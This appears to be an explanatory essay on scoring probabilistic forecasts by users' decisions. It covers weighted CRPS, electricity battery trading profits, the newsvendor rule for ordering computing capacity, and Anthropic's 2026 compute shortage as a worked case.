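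Ehm and colleagues drew the diagram for ten forecasters who each gave probabilities for 21 world events, using artificial data designed to resemble a real forecasting survey. Only three of the 45 pairs of forecasters had one who was at least as good as the other for every user. One forecaster had the lowest regret over much of the range, but four others each had lower regret than everyone else for users with some other ratio.

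A second example used real forecasts of US recessions over 186 quarters. A survey of professional forecasters had lower regret at every ratio than a statistical model based on interest rates, but the advantage was statistically clear only at low ratios.

### Scoring a whole distribution over dates

The formula for yes-or-no events does not extend to every proper score when there are three or more possible outcomes, such as which of three laboratories will reach a milestone first. Ehm and colleagues explain that the simple decisions have no equally tidy counterpart there. Fortunately, the CRPS is a sum of Brier scores, so it can still be broken down into simple decisions:

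CRPS = ∫ (*F*(*t*) − *y*(*t*))² d*t*

*F*(*t*) is the stated probability that the milestone arrives by date *t*, and *y*(*t*) is 1 if it has arrived by then and 0 if it hasn't. Since each Brier score is itself a sum over users, the CRPS is twice the total regret of users with every combination of deadline and cost–loss ratio, all counted equally. (Grouping the same regrets by ratio instead of by deadline turns the CRPS into a sum of quantile losses, which suit decisions about how much to buy.)

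Few users care equally about every deadline. The threshold-weighted CRPS, which Gneiting and Ranjan proposed in 2011, multiplies the squared difference at each date by a weight *w*(*t*). *Evaluating Extreme Precipitation Forecasts* (2025), a study of rain forecasts, says that the weights should depend on the thresholds at which users make decisions. *Weighted scoringRules* (2023) suggests basing the weights on official warning levels, with either a sharp cut-off or a gradual rise.

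The same method works for years. Suppose a milestone arrives during 2029, and two forecasters had given these probabilities that it would arrive by the end of each year:

| | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 | 2030 | 2031 | 2032 | Sum of squared differences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow forecast | 5% | 10% | 30% | 60% | 90% | 100% | 0.67 |
| Fast forecast | 30% | 50% | 80% | 90% | 100% | 100% | 0.39 |

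With one deadline a year, all weighted equally, the fast forecast wins. But if the user is a company deciding whether to protect a product that it will withdraw at the end of 2028, only the first two deadlines matter. On those, the slow forecast wins, with a score of 0.0125 against 0.34 for the fast one.

AI timeline scores need weighting anyway, because many forecasters leave some chance that the milestone never arrives. If someone gives "never" a 5% chance and the milestone does arrive, each later year adds at least 0.05² = 0.0025 to the CRPS, so the total is infinite however good the forecast was for the next twenty years. Giving no weight to deadlines after, say, 2050 keeps the score finite.

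The weights must depend on the deadline, not on what happened. *Weighted verification tools to evaluate univariate and multivariate forecasts* (2022) explains that weighting a proper score by the outcome generally makes it improper. The most tempting version of this mistake is to look only at the cases where something dramatic occurred. In *Forecaster's Dilemma*, Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015) simulated an ideal forecaster and an "extremist" who added 2.5 to each ideal forecast. Over all cases, the ideal forecaster's average error was 0.64 and the extremist's was 2.51. Over only the highest 5% of outcomes, the extremist had the lower average error, 1.16 against 1.35.

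Judging AI forecasters only on milestones that have arrived would have the same effect. In the four-milestone example, anyone who gave every milestone a 100% chance would have a perfect record on the two that arrived. Waghmare and Ziegel report a related finding by Rindt and colleagues, who showed in 2022 that several popular scores for predicted dates are improper when some of the events are still pending.

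Weighting has a drawback even when the score stays proper. Lerch and colleagues doubted that weighted scores were better than ordinary ones at telling forecasters apart. *Weighted scoring rules and hypothesis testing* (2016) argues in response that they are useful when the user cares about only part of the range, since a forecast may be good there and poor elsewhere. The company withdrawing its product in 2028 is such a user.

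### Whose decisions should count?

The case for equal weights is strongest when nobody knows who will use the forecast. Ehm and colleagues give the example of national weather centres, whose forecasts go to many users with unknown or confidential costs. Published AI timelines are similar, because the same forecast may reach a laboratory, a charity and a legislator, and the forecaster may never learn how they used it. Equal weights also keep the score strictly proper.

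Equal weights are still a choice. The Brier score spreads users evenly over the cost–loss ratio. The logarithmic score spreads them evenly over its log-odds, so ratios with odds between 1:100 and 1:10 count as much as those between 1:10 and 1:1. Neither is obviously neutral. Both also weight users as if they all had the same amount to lose, although a chip manufacturer may have a thousand times more at stake than the warehouse company.

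The AUC, a popular measure in machine learning, is the chance that a randomly chosen event that happened had a higher forecast probability than a randomly chosen one that didn't. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) describes Hand's finding that, for well-calibrated forecasts, the AUC is also a weighted sum of users' regrets. Flores and colleagues explain that the weights come from the forecaster's own probabilities, so comparing two forecasters on AUC in effect weights users differently for each forecaster.

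When the users are known, weighting all thresholds equally can give the wrong answer. Assel and colleagues argued in 2017 that the Brier score includes thresholds that no doctor would use. Flores and colleagues illustrate the problem with tamoxifen, a drug for preventing breast cancer. Different guidelines recommend it above a risk of 1.66%, 2% or 3%. An even spread of users from 0 to 1 puts less than 1.4% of the weight in that range. Flores and colleagues compared four models for predicting breast cancer. The one they had tuned to a 2% threshold had by far the worst Brier score, 0.0415 against 0.0263 for the other three. When they counted only thresholds from 1.66% to 3%, it had the best score, about 18% lower than the others.

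Their method needs only a lowest and a highest plausible ratio, *a* and *b*. Move any forecast below *a* up to *a*, and any forecast above *b* down to *b*. With the factor of two restored, the average regret of users in the range is:

((1 − *p*)² − (1 − *b*)²) ÷ 2(*b* − *a*) if the event happens

(*p*² − *a*²) ÷ 2(*b* − *a*) if it does not

If everyone who relied on forecasters A and B had a ratio between 0.1 and 0.3, A's one bad forecast would give an average regret of (0.9² − 0.7²) ÷ 0.4 = 0.8, and B's two false alarms would give 2 × (0.3² − 0.1²) ÷ 0.4 = 0.4. B would be the better forecaster for these users, despite having the worse Brier score.

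A forecaster can help all users at once by being calibrated, meaning that events given a 20% chance happen about 20% of the time, and likewise for every other probability. Foster and Hart (2026) prove in *Proper Calibeating* that, in the long run, no user whose possible gains and losses are limited could do better by systematically reinterpreting calibrated forecasts, for example by treating every 20% as 30%. But calibration doesn't settle which of two forecasters to follow. Foster and Hart also construct two perfectly calibrated forecasters for whom success on squared error does not carry over to another proper score. B was perfectly calibrated too, having said 50% four times and seen two milestones arrive, but was still the worse choice for most cost–loss ratios.

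The economist Andrew Patton argued in 2015 that people who commission forecasts should name the exact score they will use. Ehm and colleagues agree where forecasters are paid, and recommend Murphy diagrams where no single score is available. Naming the weights in advance also prevents people from choosing them to suit the result. Otherwise, once the four milestones have been decided, A's supporters can quote the regret at a ratio of 0.6 and B's supporters can quote it at 0.1, and both figures will be correct.

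## Does trading profit rank forecasts reliably, even in energy?

Trading profit can fail to rank forecasts correctly even in battery trading, which should be the easiest place to use it because prices are public and every day brings a new trial. In *Probabilistic Forecasting for Day-ahead Electricity Prices, Battery Trading Strategies*, Hirsch and Ziel (2026) tested profit as a score for probabilistic forecasts, which assign probabilities to a range of possible prices for each hour. They found that one popular trading rule can reward forecasters for misstating their uncertainty. That incentive disappears when the trader makes the best use of each forecast, but a good forecast and a bad one may still earn the same profit.

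### Limit orders and overstated uncertainty

The batteries described so far mostly bought and sold at whatever price the market set. A trader with a probabilistic forecast can place limit orders instead, which go through only if the price is good enough. Uniejewski (2023), in *Smoothing Quantile Regression Averaging*, introduced a rule for choosing the limits, and Hirsch and Ziel list seven studies that use it or a close variant:

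1. The trader finds the hours with the lowest and highest median forecasts.
2. The trader picks a risk level, such as 10%.
3. In the cheap hour, the trader offers to buy at any price up to the forecast's 90th percentile. In the expensive hour, the trader offers to sell at any price down to the 10th percentile.
4. If the auction prices fall within the limits, the trader pays and receives the auction prices, not the limits.

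Sometimes only one of the two orders goes through, which leaves the battery too full or too empty. Uniejewski's trader corrects this the next day with an extra order at any price. Hirsch and Ziel simplify the rule by assuming that either both orders go through or neither does.

A forecaster who overstates the uncertainty sets the 90th percentile too high and the 10th percentile too low. More trades then go through, but the extra ones are less profitable on average. Hirsch and Ziel simulated several markets to see which effect is larger. The table covers two of them at a risk level of 10%, for 1 MWh and a battery that loses no energy. In the first, prices in the two hours average €50 and €100, with a standard deviation of €10. In the second, they average €90 and €100, with a standard deviation of €20. Prices in the two hours vary independently.

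| Average prices | Stated standard deviation | Trades that go through | Average profit per trade | Expected daily profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| €50 and €100 | €5 (too low) | 55% | €58.79 | €32.12 |
| €50 and €100 | €10 (honest) | 81% | €53.90 | €43.66 |
| €50 and €100 | €20 (too high) | 99% | €50.30 | €49.78 |
| €90 and €100 | €10 (too low) | 55% | €27.58 | €15.07 |
| €90 and €100 | €20 (honest) | 81% | €17.80 | €14.42 |
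| €90 and €100 | €40 (too high) | 99% | €10.60 | €10.49 |

The honest forecast doesn't earn the most in either market. In the first, a forecaster can raise the profit by 14% by doubling the stated uncertainty. In the second, doubling it would cut the profit by 27%, while halving it would add about 5%.

### Why honesty doesn't pay

The rule sets each limit without regard to whether the trade would make money. In the first market, the honest forecast gives a buying limit of €62.82. If the price is €65, the trader refuses to buy, despite expecting to sell for about €100. A forecaster who overstates the uncertainty stops the trader from turning down good trades. In the second market, the honest limits are €115.63 for buying and €74.37 for selling, which allow too many losing trades. The best limits would be about €107 and €83, so the forecaster can help the trader by understating the uncertainty.

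The problem would disappear if the trader worked out the best limits from the forecast, because the score would then be proper. Dawid and Musio (2014), in *Theory and Applications of Proper Scoring Rules*, make the same point about "virtually any decision problem". The quantile rule doesn't choose the best action, so the resulting score isn't guaranteed to be proper.

The same thing could happen with AI timelines. Suppose the first call-centre company signs a lease that ends in the forecaster's median year, instead of the year when the probability of arrival reaches 20%. A forecaster who believes the 20% point is 2029 and the median is 2033 could expect to save the company money by reporting 2029 as the median.

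Uniejewski's rule also treats each hour separately, although electricity prices tend to rise and fall together. If a cold, windless day adds €30 to every price, the gap between the cheap and expensive hours stays the same, but the buying price may exceed its limit and stop the trade. Prices that move together help a battery owner by making the gap easier to predict. In Hirsch and Ziel's simulations, however, fewer trades went through when the correlation between the two prices was higher.

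Limit orders can still be useful. In Uniejewski's test on Spanish prices, limits at the 3rd and 97th percentiles raised profit per MWh by up to 3.5% compared with accepting any price. But it is hard to tell how much of a forecast's profit under the rule comes from skill. In *Ranking probabilistic forecasting models with different loss functions*, Serafin and Uniejewski (2024) took nine models of German prices and traded each day on whichever had done best over the previous 30 days, using several definitions of "best". The most profitable definition, at almost every risk level, was based on how often both limit orders would have gone through. A forecaster can do well on that measure just by giving ranges that are too wide.

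The trading rule can also change which forecast earns the most. In *Foundation models for electricity price forecasting and battery arbitrage*, Lipiecki and Weron (2026) used five years of prices from Germany, Poland and Spain to test general-purpose models trained on large collections of other data. One family, TabPFN, beat two specialised electricity models on every statistical measure in all three countries. It also earned the most when the trader accepted any price or used riskier limits. With more cautious limits, one of the specialised models earned more. That model may be better for cautious traders, or its errors may happen to suit the rule, and we can't tell which from profits alone.

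### Different forecasts, identical trades

Even the best possible trading uses only part of a forecast. A one-hour battery that completes one cycle a day needs to know only when to buy and when to sell. Suppose these are the prices per MWh on one day:

| Time | Actual price | Forecast price |
|---|---|---|
| 1 a.m. | €20 | €20 |
| 2–4 a.m. | €30 | €60 |
| 10 a.m.–noon | €60 | €30 |
| 1–3 p.m. | €60 | €90 |
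| 6 p.m. | €100 | €100 |
| 7–9 p.m. | €90 | €60 |
| All other hours | €60 | €60 |

The forecast is wrong by €30 in each of 12 hours, but a one-hour battery still buys at 1 a.m. and sells at 6 p.m., as it would with perfect foresight. Before energy losses and running costs, it earns the maximum of €80 per MWh.

A four-hour battery with the same capacity takes four hours to fill and four to empty. If its owner followed the forecast, they would charge at 1 a.m. and from 10 a.m. to noon, then discharge from 1 to 3 p.m. and at 6 p.m. They would buy at an average of €50 and sell at an average of €70, for a profit of €20 per MWh. With perfect foresight, they would have bought at an average of €27.50 and sold at €92.50, for a profit of €65. The forecast therefore captures 31% of the possible profit for this battery, compared with 100% for the other.

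Hirsch and Ziel use this kind of example to prove that battery profit is not a strictly proper score, since a very different forecast may do as well as an honest one. They conclude that profit can have low discriminatory power, meaning it may not separate better forecasts from worse ones. A company that chose its forecaster by the profits of a one-hour battery could therefore do badly if it were still using that forecaster after buying a four-hour battery.

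The 192 German forecasts provide some evidence that the link between accuracy and profit depends on the battery. By the end of 2024, how well a forecast matched the shape of the day's prices had become a poor guide to profit for the one-hour battery. For the three-hour battery, Maciejowska, Lipiecki and Uniejewski found that the correlation between this match and profit never fell below 0.62.

A risk-averse trader uses more of the forecast but can still miss large errors. Suppose the buying and selling prices each have a standard deviation of €10 and a correlation of 0.5. The standard deviation of the gap between them is then:

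√(10² + 10² − 2 × 0.5 × 10 × 10) = €10

Another forecaster gives each price a standard deviation of €20 and puts the correlation at 0.875:

√(20² + 20² − 2 × 0.875 × 20 × 20) = €10

If both forecasters give the same average prices and assume normal distributions, they predict the same profit and the same risk for this trade, even though one thinks each price is twice as uncertain as the other does.

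Profits are also a poor measure of forecasts on days when a trader does nothing. Hirsch and Ziel point out that a trader may need a good forecast to see that no trade is worth making.

### More profit from a worse forecast

Hirsch and Ziel then tested seven forecasting models on 1,831 days of German prices, from the end of 2018 to the end of 2023. The battery held 10 MWh and took one, two or four hours to fill, with one or two cycles a day. When the trader maximised expected profit, the models with the best statistical scores also produced the highest profits.

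The results changed when the trader was risk-averse. Each model generated 2,500 scenarios for the next day's prices. In the most cautious setting, the trader chose the trades with the highest average profit in the worst 10% of scenarios, a measure called conditional value at risk. Each forecast also implied a profit floor that actual profits should have fallen below on 10% of days. The table shows five of the models:

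| Forecasting model | CRPS (lower is better) | Days below the floor (should be 10%) |
|---|---|---|
| Full price distribution, with links between hours | 10.8 | 16–19% |
| Regression with normally distributed errors | 13.2 | 22–23% |
| Regression with errors drawn from the past | 13.5 | 32–33% |
| Last week's prices, with errors drawn from the past | 29.2 | 40–43% |
| Prices from random past days | 56.3 | 6–7% |

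*Ranges cover the different batteries and numbers of cycles.*

The regression with errors drawn from the past earned the highest total profit, even though its CRPS was about 25% worse than that of the full-distribution model. Its profits also fell below the floor more than three times as often as they should have. In a less cautious setting, which looked at the worst 25% of scenarios, it again earned the most and fell below its floor on 42–43% of days. Hirsch and Ziel's text puts the excess across these two settings at 11 to 23 percentage points, but their table gives 17 to 23. (The table's caption also reverses the meaning of plus and minus signs, so the figures here follow the text.)

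A likely explanation is that the regression made risky trades look safe, so the trader took more of them. The extra risk increased profit over these five years, but it was more than the trader had agreed to take. The choice of score is partly at fault, since total profit ignores the risk the trader was trying to limit.

The Sharpe ratio, which is the average daily profit divided by its standard deviation, takes some account of risk. But the forecast made from random past days, which had by far the worst CRPS, had surprisingly high Sharpe ratios in the risk-averse tests. Hirsch and Ziel think this is because the forecast led to very cautious trades with low but steady profits.

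The rules of the battery test also affected the results. Many studies allow only one purchase and one sale a day. This limit made no difference to a one-hour battery when the trader cared only about expected profit, but a risk-averse trader could earn more by spreading trades over several hours. The forecast from random past days was among those that gained most, so the limit had made it look worse than it was.

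Scoring each model on how well it predicted the risk of its own trades may favor a model that chooses very safe trades, because their results are easy to predict. Hirsch and Ziel therefore had every model predict the profits from every other model's trades. If several models predict the profits from a trader's trades better than the model that chose them, the trader has reason to doubt those choices. The full-distribution models did best on this test, including on trades chosen by the regression that had earned the most. The test covers only the hours in which somebody traded.

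### Should the decision or the general score come first?

Hirsch and Ziel describe two extreme views, one of which is that only the decision matters, so users should rank forecasts by the results they produce. Users could even drop the separate forecast and train a model to choose the trades directly. This makes most sense for someone who will keep making the same decision under the same conditions.

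On the other view, forecasters should aim for the best result on a strictly proper score and let users decide how to apply the forecasts. Hirsch and Ziel see a strong case that such forecasts will work well for many decisions and continue to do so when the decisions change. But when forecasts are imperfect, a better score doesn't guarantee better decisions. In the four-milestone example, forecaster A had the better Brier score but was the worse choice for the warehouse company.

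They recommend using strictly proper scores, checks that fit the user's aims, and profit together. If the same model does best on all three, the evidence for it is strong. If the results differ, the user can look for the reason. In the German test, the CRPS and the number of days below the floor both counted against the model with the highest profit.

### Training a forecast to make money

Some researchers go further and train forecasting models on profit. Mukherjee and Panda found that this can leave the overall price level badly wrong, because a battery's trades hardly depend on that level and so the profit gives the model little information about it. With 150 training steps at each update, the forecast level was off by about 2,450 rupees per MWh, roughly a quarter of India's price cap. With 5,000 steps, the error fell to about 430 rupees. A battery owner might not notice either error,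 but a power station owner deciding whether to run the plant would. Mukherjee and Panda suggest taking the price level from a separate model.

The resulting numbers can also be hard to interpret. A model trained on squared error predicts the mean, and one trained on absolute error predicts the median. Maciejowska and colleagues explain that a model trained on profit may produce a number with no such plain meaning. An energy company may also use the same forecast for generation, trading and risk management, each with its own costs, so no single profit formula suits them all. Many companies buy their forecasts from outside and can't change how the models are trained.

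Training on profit also takes much more computation, and some methods that do it have earned less than ordinary forecasts. Hirsch and Ziel suggest that the weak link between forecasts and profits may make learning difficult, because a model can change its forecast a lot without changing any trades. But if researchers know in advance which parts of the forecast affect the decision, they can concentrate on those.

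Mukherjee and Panda also tested their models on 53 later days, when 62% of Indian prices were at the cap. None of the profit-trained models beat an ordinary regression or the plain average of three forecasts, although most of the differences from the average were not statistically significant. They limit their conclusion to the versions they tested and cite Alkhulaifi and colleagues, who reported strong results from this kind of training in a different energy-storage setting.

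## How would a forecast be scored against a decision to buy computing capacity?

Buying computing capacity is more like battery trading than any other decision that depends on AI timelines. The buyer commits money before knowing the outcome, and the payoff is in dollars. A company can lose money by paying for idle machines, or by turning customers away because it ordered too few. A battery owner learns the result the next day, but a buyer of computing capacity has to wait longer. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, told Patel in February 2026 that data centres take a year or two to build or reserve.

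The sums are also far larger. Stanciuc (2026), in *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion*, reports Bloomberg's count of future spending commitments by Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle as of 30 October 2026. The total consists of $1.3 trillion in future leases, some lasting 30 years, and $1.9 trillion in other orders. It is only a rough guide to AI spending, because the companies report their commitments differently and some of the money is for other things. Still, a forecast that changed these commitments by 1% would move about $30 billion.

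### The newsvendor rule

Economists call this kind of choice the newsvendor problem, after a newspaper seller who must decide how many copies to buy before knowing how many will sell. Let *s* be the cost of being one unit short and *w* the cost of one unit standing idle. If the company has already ordered *a* units, one more will save *s* if demand is above *a* and waste *w* if it isn't. With *F*(*a*) as the probability that demand is *a* or less, the extra unit is worth ordering as long as:

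(1 − *F*(*a*)) × *s* > *F*(*a*) × *w*

which is the same as:

*F*(*a*) < *s* ÷ (*s* + *w*)

The company should therefore order the amount at the *s* ÷ (*s* + *w*) quantile of forecast demand. This fraction is called the critical ratio. When the forecast covers only a few possible amounts, the company should order the smallest one at which the cumulative probability reaches the critical ratio (*Survey of Data-driven Newsvendor*, 2024).

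If the two costs are equal, the ratio is 0.5 and the company orders the median. If a shortage costs nine times as much as a surplus, it orders the 90th percentile. The 20% threshold for the first call-centre company's lease was also a critical ratio.

The cost of a shortage depends on whether the company can rent more capacity at the last minute. If it can't, *s* is the profit lost on the customers it turns away. If it can, *s* is only the extra price. Suppose a unit costs $1 billion under a long contract and $1.5 billion at short notice, and idle units can't be resold. Then *s* is $0.5 billion, *w* is $1 billion, and the company should order the 33rd percentile of its forecast.

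### Quantile loss

With perfect foresight, the company would order exactly the amount demanded, *z*. Its regret is therefore *s* for each missing unit or *w* for each idle one. Dividing by *s* + *w*, and writing *q* for the critical ratio, gives:

*q* × (*z* − *a*) if demand is above the order

(1 − *q*) × (*a* − *z*) if demand is below the order

This is the quantile loss. Its expected value is lowest when *a* is the *q* quantile, as *Neural Multi-Quantile Forecasting for Optimal Inventory Management* (2021) explains, so a forecaster asked for that quantile minimizes their expected loss by stating it honestly. At a ratio of 0.5, the loss is half the absolute error, so absolute error is the right score only for a buyer whose two costs are equal.

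### Two forecasts of demand

An invented company has to order capacity for two years from now. One unit is the amount it uses today, and each missing or idle unit costs $1 billion. Two forecasters agree that demand will grow 3, 10 or 30 times but give different probabilities:

| Growth in demand | Forecaster A | Forecaster B | Regret after ordering 3 | Regret after ordering 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
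| 3 times | 55% | 25% | 0 | $7 billion |
| 10 times | 35% | 35% | $7 billion | 0 |
| 30 times | 10% | 40% | $27 billion | $20 billion |

The critical ratio is 0.5, so the company orders the smallest quantity at which the cumulative probability of demand reaches 50%. A's cumulative probability is 55% at 3 units, so a company that trusts A orders 3. B's is 25% at 3 units and 60% at 10, so a company that trusts B orders 10. Relative to A's forecast, B's is worth $7 billion if demand grows 10-fold or 30-fold and −$7 billion if it only triples.

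General scores can be better for the forecast that led to the worse decision. If demand grows tenfold, the two logarithmic scores are equal, since both forecasters gave that outcome 35%. A has the better CRPS, at 2.3 against 3.6 for B. Yet the company that followed B has no regret, and the one that followed A has lost $7 billion. The CRPS covers every critical ratio, including those between 0.6 and 0.9, at which a company would have ordered 30 units on B's forecast and left 20 idle.

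Now suppose an idle unit costs $4 billion and a missing one still costs $1 billion. The ratio falls to 0.2, and both forecasts lead to an order of 3. The forecasts are therefore worth the same whatever happens, even though B gives thirtyfold growth four times the probability that A does. This is true whenever an idle unit costs at least three times as much as a missing one.

### When a large order can bankrupt the company

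So far, we have assumed that each idle unit costs the same. *A new generalized newsvendor model with random demand* (2020) allows losses that don't rise in a straight line. For example, losses can jump abruptly when one more idle unit bankrupts the company.

Go back to equal costs of $1 billion, but suppose the company fails if more than five units stand idle, and that failure costs a further $50 billion. A company that trusts A still orders 3. For one that trusts B, the expected costs are:

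| Order | Expected cost if the company can't fail | Expected cost if it can |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | $13.25 billion | $13.25 billion |
| 8 | $10.75 billion | $10.75 billion |
| 10 | $9.75 billion | $22.25 billion |
| 30 | $13.75 billion | $43.75 billion |

The best order drops from 10 to 8, which is the most the company can order and still survive if demand only triples. No quantile of B's forecast equals 8, because B gives eightfold growth no chance.

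The risk of failure also lowers the threshold for placing the larger order from a 50% chance that demand only triples to 3.7%. Going from 8 units to 10 saves $2 billion if demand grows at least tenfold and costs $52 billion if it only triples, so the larger order is worth the risk only if the chance of a tripling is below 2 ÷ 54. The company now needs a forecaster who can tell a 2% chance of weak demand from a 5% chance, and quantile loss at the median barely rewards that skill. The scorer should instead use the full regret, including the $50 billion.

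The score also depends on whose regret is counted. Shareholders can lose only the value of their shares, and lenders and landlords bear any further losses. Counting only shareholders' losses would therefore give better scores to forecasts that encourage very large orders.

### Anthropic's plan and its shortage

Amodei had described the problem as a "real dilemma" in December 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic CEO Says Some Tech Firms Too Risky With AI Spending* (2025). He put numbers on it in the interview with Patel, which Ma (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei explains his spending caution*, dates to Friday 13 February. Anthropic's revenue had been growing about tenfold a year and was running at about $10 billion a year. Two more such years would take it to $1 trillion at the end of 2027. But if Amodei ordered $1 trillion a year of capacity to match and revenue came to only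 $800 billion, he said, there was "no hedge on earth" that could prevent bankruptcy. (Futures on computing capacity would be one such hedge.)

A fairly small error in the forecast growth rate would leave revenue far below the $1 trillion bill. If revenue grew fivefold each year instead of tenfold, it would reach $250 billion. If the tenfold growth came a year late, revenue would be $100 billion. Amodei therefore bought less capacity and accepted some risk that Anthropic could not serve all its customers.

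Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told a developer conference on 6 May that the company had planned for growth of 10 times a year but "we saw 80x", VentureBeat reported. He gave this as the reason for its "difficulties with compute". Anthropic had said in April that demand was straining its service, especially at peak hours. Most of the capacity in its earlier deals wasn't due until late 2026 or early 2027, so it rented all of Colossus 1, a Memphis data centre with more than 220,000 processors built by Elon Musk's company xAI.

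*Anthropic grew 80-fold in a single quarter* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that users complained about strict limits on Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and that some cancelled their subscriptions. Three software bugs had also made the tool worse since March, so a scorer couldn't attribute every lost customer to the shortage of computing capacity.

### Eightyfold growth that lasted a quarter

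The headline of that article omits that the 80-fold growth in revenue and usage was annualised, which means it is the growth that would result if the first quarter's pace continued for a year. A company that only tripled in one quarter would have annualised growth of 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 81-fold.

The pace didn't last. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Anthropic, Amended*, give third-quarter revenue of $16.96 billion, from the prospectus for Anthropic's planned share sale, along with the increases from quarter to quarter. The last two rows follow from those figures:

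| Quarter of 2026 | Growth over the previous quarter | Annualised growth |
|---|---|---|
| First (Amodei's figure) | about 3 times | 80 times |
| Second | 2.4 times | 36 times |
| Third | 1.5 times | 4.6 times |

Year-on-year growth was much steadier than any of these. Revenue in the first half of 2026 was 14 times that of the first half of 2025 (Tully 2026, *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*).

Measured by revenue, demand was one and a half to two times the planned level, not eight times, which is enough to cause a shortage. VentureBeat puts annualised revenue at about $9 billion at the end of 2025 and $30 billion in April, and Fortune (2026) puts it at $47 billion in May. Steady growth of tenfold a year from $9 billion would have reached about $19 billion by the end of April and $23 billion by the end of May.

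The forecast for the full year may still turn out close. If revenue grows as fast in the fourth quarter as in the third, fourth-quarter revenue will be about $25 billion. That is an annual rate of $100 billion, about 11 times the rate at the end of 2025. But Anthropic's demand arrived early in the year, and a correct total for December doesn't help customers in April. A forecast for capacity planning needs to be scored on the demand at each date when new capacity can come online.

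### Was Anthropic too cautious?

A company that follows the newsvendor rule with a critical ratio of 0.2 and an accurate forecast should run short about 80% of the time. The shortage was one of the two risks Amodei had said Anthropic was accepting, and a single outcome can't show whether Anthropic judged the odds well.

The spring shortage is also evidence about a different order from the one Amodei discussed in February. Given the lead times, Anthropic would have needed to order most of its capacity for spring 2026 in 2024 or 2025. His warning was about capacity starting at the end of 2027, and nobody yet knows what demand will be then. In February, he said Anthropic's purchases would not cover the full tenfold growth, but in May he said Anthropic had tried to plan for it. Scoring the decision would require the actual orders and their dates.

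Buying for eightyfold growth would have been worse. Such growth would have meant revenue of about $720 billion a year by the end of 2026, but third-quarter revenue was $68 billion at an annual rate.

The cost of the shortage can be partly estimated. Cape Fear Advisors quote Anthropic's statement that it used $5.0 billion of short-term capacity in the third quarter, at prices well above those in its multi-year contracts. The shortage cost is only the extra amount Anthropic paid compared with a long contract. If a long contract would have been a third cheaper, that extra amount was about $1.7 billion for the quarter. According to Tully, Anthropic held $122 billion in cash and short-term investments, so it could easily absorb this.

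The true cost may have been higher, because the extra price leaves out customers who went elsewhere and research that had to wait. Patel argued to Amodei that buying $1 trillion of capacity gains a company more if its rivals are doing the same. Growth slowed in the third quarter, although Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, mostly blames unpopular models and stronger competition. Anthropic was also lucky that xAI had spare capacity. If demand had surged at every AI company at once, there might have been none to rent.

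Ordering too much capacity is still a greater danger than ordering too little. By November, Anthropic's commitments totaled $895.4 billion, including about $213.8 billion in deals that were conditional or that a party could end. It expected to pay $69.8 billion in the year from October 2026, slightly more than a year's revenue at the third-quarter rate. Its customers have made no such commitments, and many can cut their use or leave with little or no notice, as Kahn (2026) points out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*.

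In some new projects, Anthropic now secures the data centre early but waits to order the chips until its needs "are more certain". Tully says chips and other equipment make up around 80% of a data centre's cost. Only about a fifth of the spending then depends on the early forecast, and the rest depends on a later, better-informed one. A scorer should compare each forecast with the spending that depended on it.

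### Why not just count the profit?

A battery owner's profit rises as the forecast becomes more useful for picking hours, but an AI company's profit can rise because its forecast was too low. Amodei explained this to Patel using a simplified example of a company that pays $100 billion a year for computing. Half of the computing serves customers and brings in $150 billion, and the other half trains new models, so the company makes a profit of $50 billion.

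Suppose demand turns out to be $180 billion. The company can meet it by moving $10 billion of computing from research to customers:

| | Computing for customers | Computing for research | Revenue | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast too low | $60 billion | $40 billion | $180 billion | $80 billion |
| Perfect foresight, same research share | $60 billion | $60 billion | $180 billion | $60 billion |

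The company's profit this year is $20 billion higher with the bad forecast than with perfect foresight, because that profit leaves out the value of the research. Scoring forecasters by this year's profit would therefore reward them for underestimating demand.

Renting short-term capacity to cover a shortage can reduce a company's profit. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Anthropic went from an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter to a loss of $567 million in the third. Anthropic attributed the loss mainly to the short-term capacity and to $2.0 billion of charges for matching donations. Neither quarter's result shows how good the original forecast was.

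Shortages cause another difficulty that doesn't arise with batteries, because a company that sells out sees only its sales. If the invented company orders 3 units and sells them all, it may not know whether demand was 10 units or 30, and so whether its regret was $7 billion or $27 billion. Waiting lists and last-minute rentals give some idea of the unmet demand, but a surplus is much easier to measure.

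### Capability, adoption and revenue

The order for computing capacity depends on a chain of three forecasts: when AI will reach a capability, how quickly people will adopt it, and how much revenue one company will earn from it. That revenue also depends on prices and competitors.

Amodei was much surer of when powerful AI would arrive than of when the revenue would follow. He thought a "country of geniuses in a data center", meaning large numbers of AIs as able as Nobel Prize winners, was about 50% likely within one to two years, perhaps three, and at least 95% likely within ten. But he said trillions of dollars in revenue could take another year or two, or conceivably five. An AI might invent a cure quickly, for example, but somebody would still have to test it, manufacture it and get it approved.

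Patel doubted that the gap would be so long. He argued that if existing companies were slow to use the AIs, the AIs could start their own companies or work on improving AI. Their disagreement is partly about what the milestone means, since a system that can build its own businesses depends less on customers than one that can only answer difficult questions.

Revenue can also grow before a milestone is reached. Anthropic's revenue surge in early 2026 came largely from programmers using Claude Code and didn't require a country of geniuses. Scoring a forecast of that milestone by Anthropic's sales would therefore be a mistake.

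A timeline forecaster should answer for the capability forecast, and for adoption or revenue only if they forecast those too. To separate the parts, the company can write down in advance what it expects demand to be with and without the milestone. Suppose the invented company, with equal costs and no risk of failure, uses these probabilities:

| Milestone reached by the deadline? | Demand grows 3 times | 10 times | 30 times |
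|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 10% | 30% | 60% |
| No | 60% | 35% | 5% |

If a forecaster gives the milestone a probability of *p*, the chance that demand only triples is 0.6 − 0.5*p*, and the chance that it grows tenfold or less is 0.95 − 0.55*p*. Under the newsvendor rule, the company orders 3 units if *p* is 20% or less, 10 units if it is between 20% and about 82%, and 30 units if it is higher. Forecasts of 30% and 80% lead to the same order, so they have the same value to this company.

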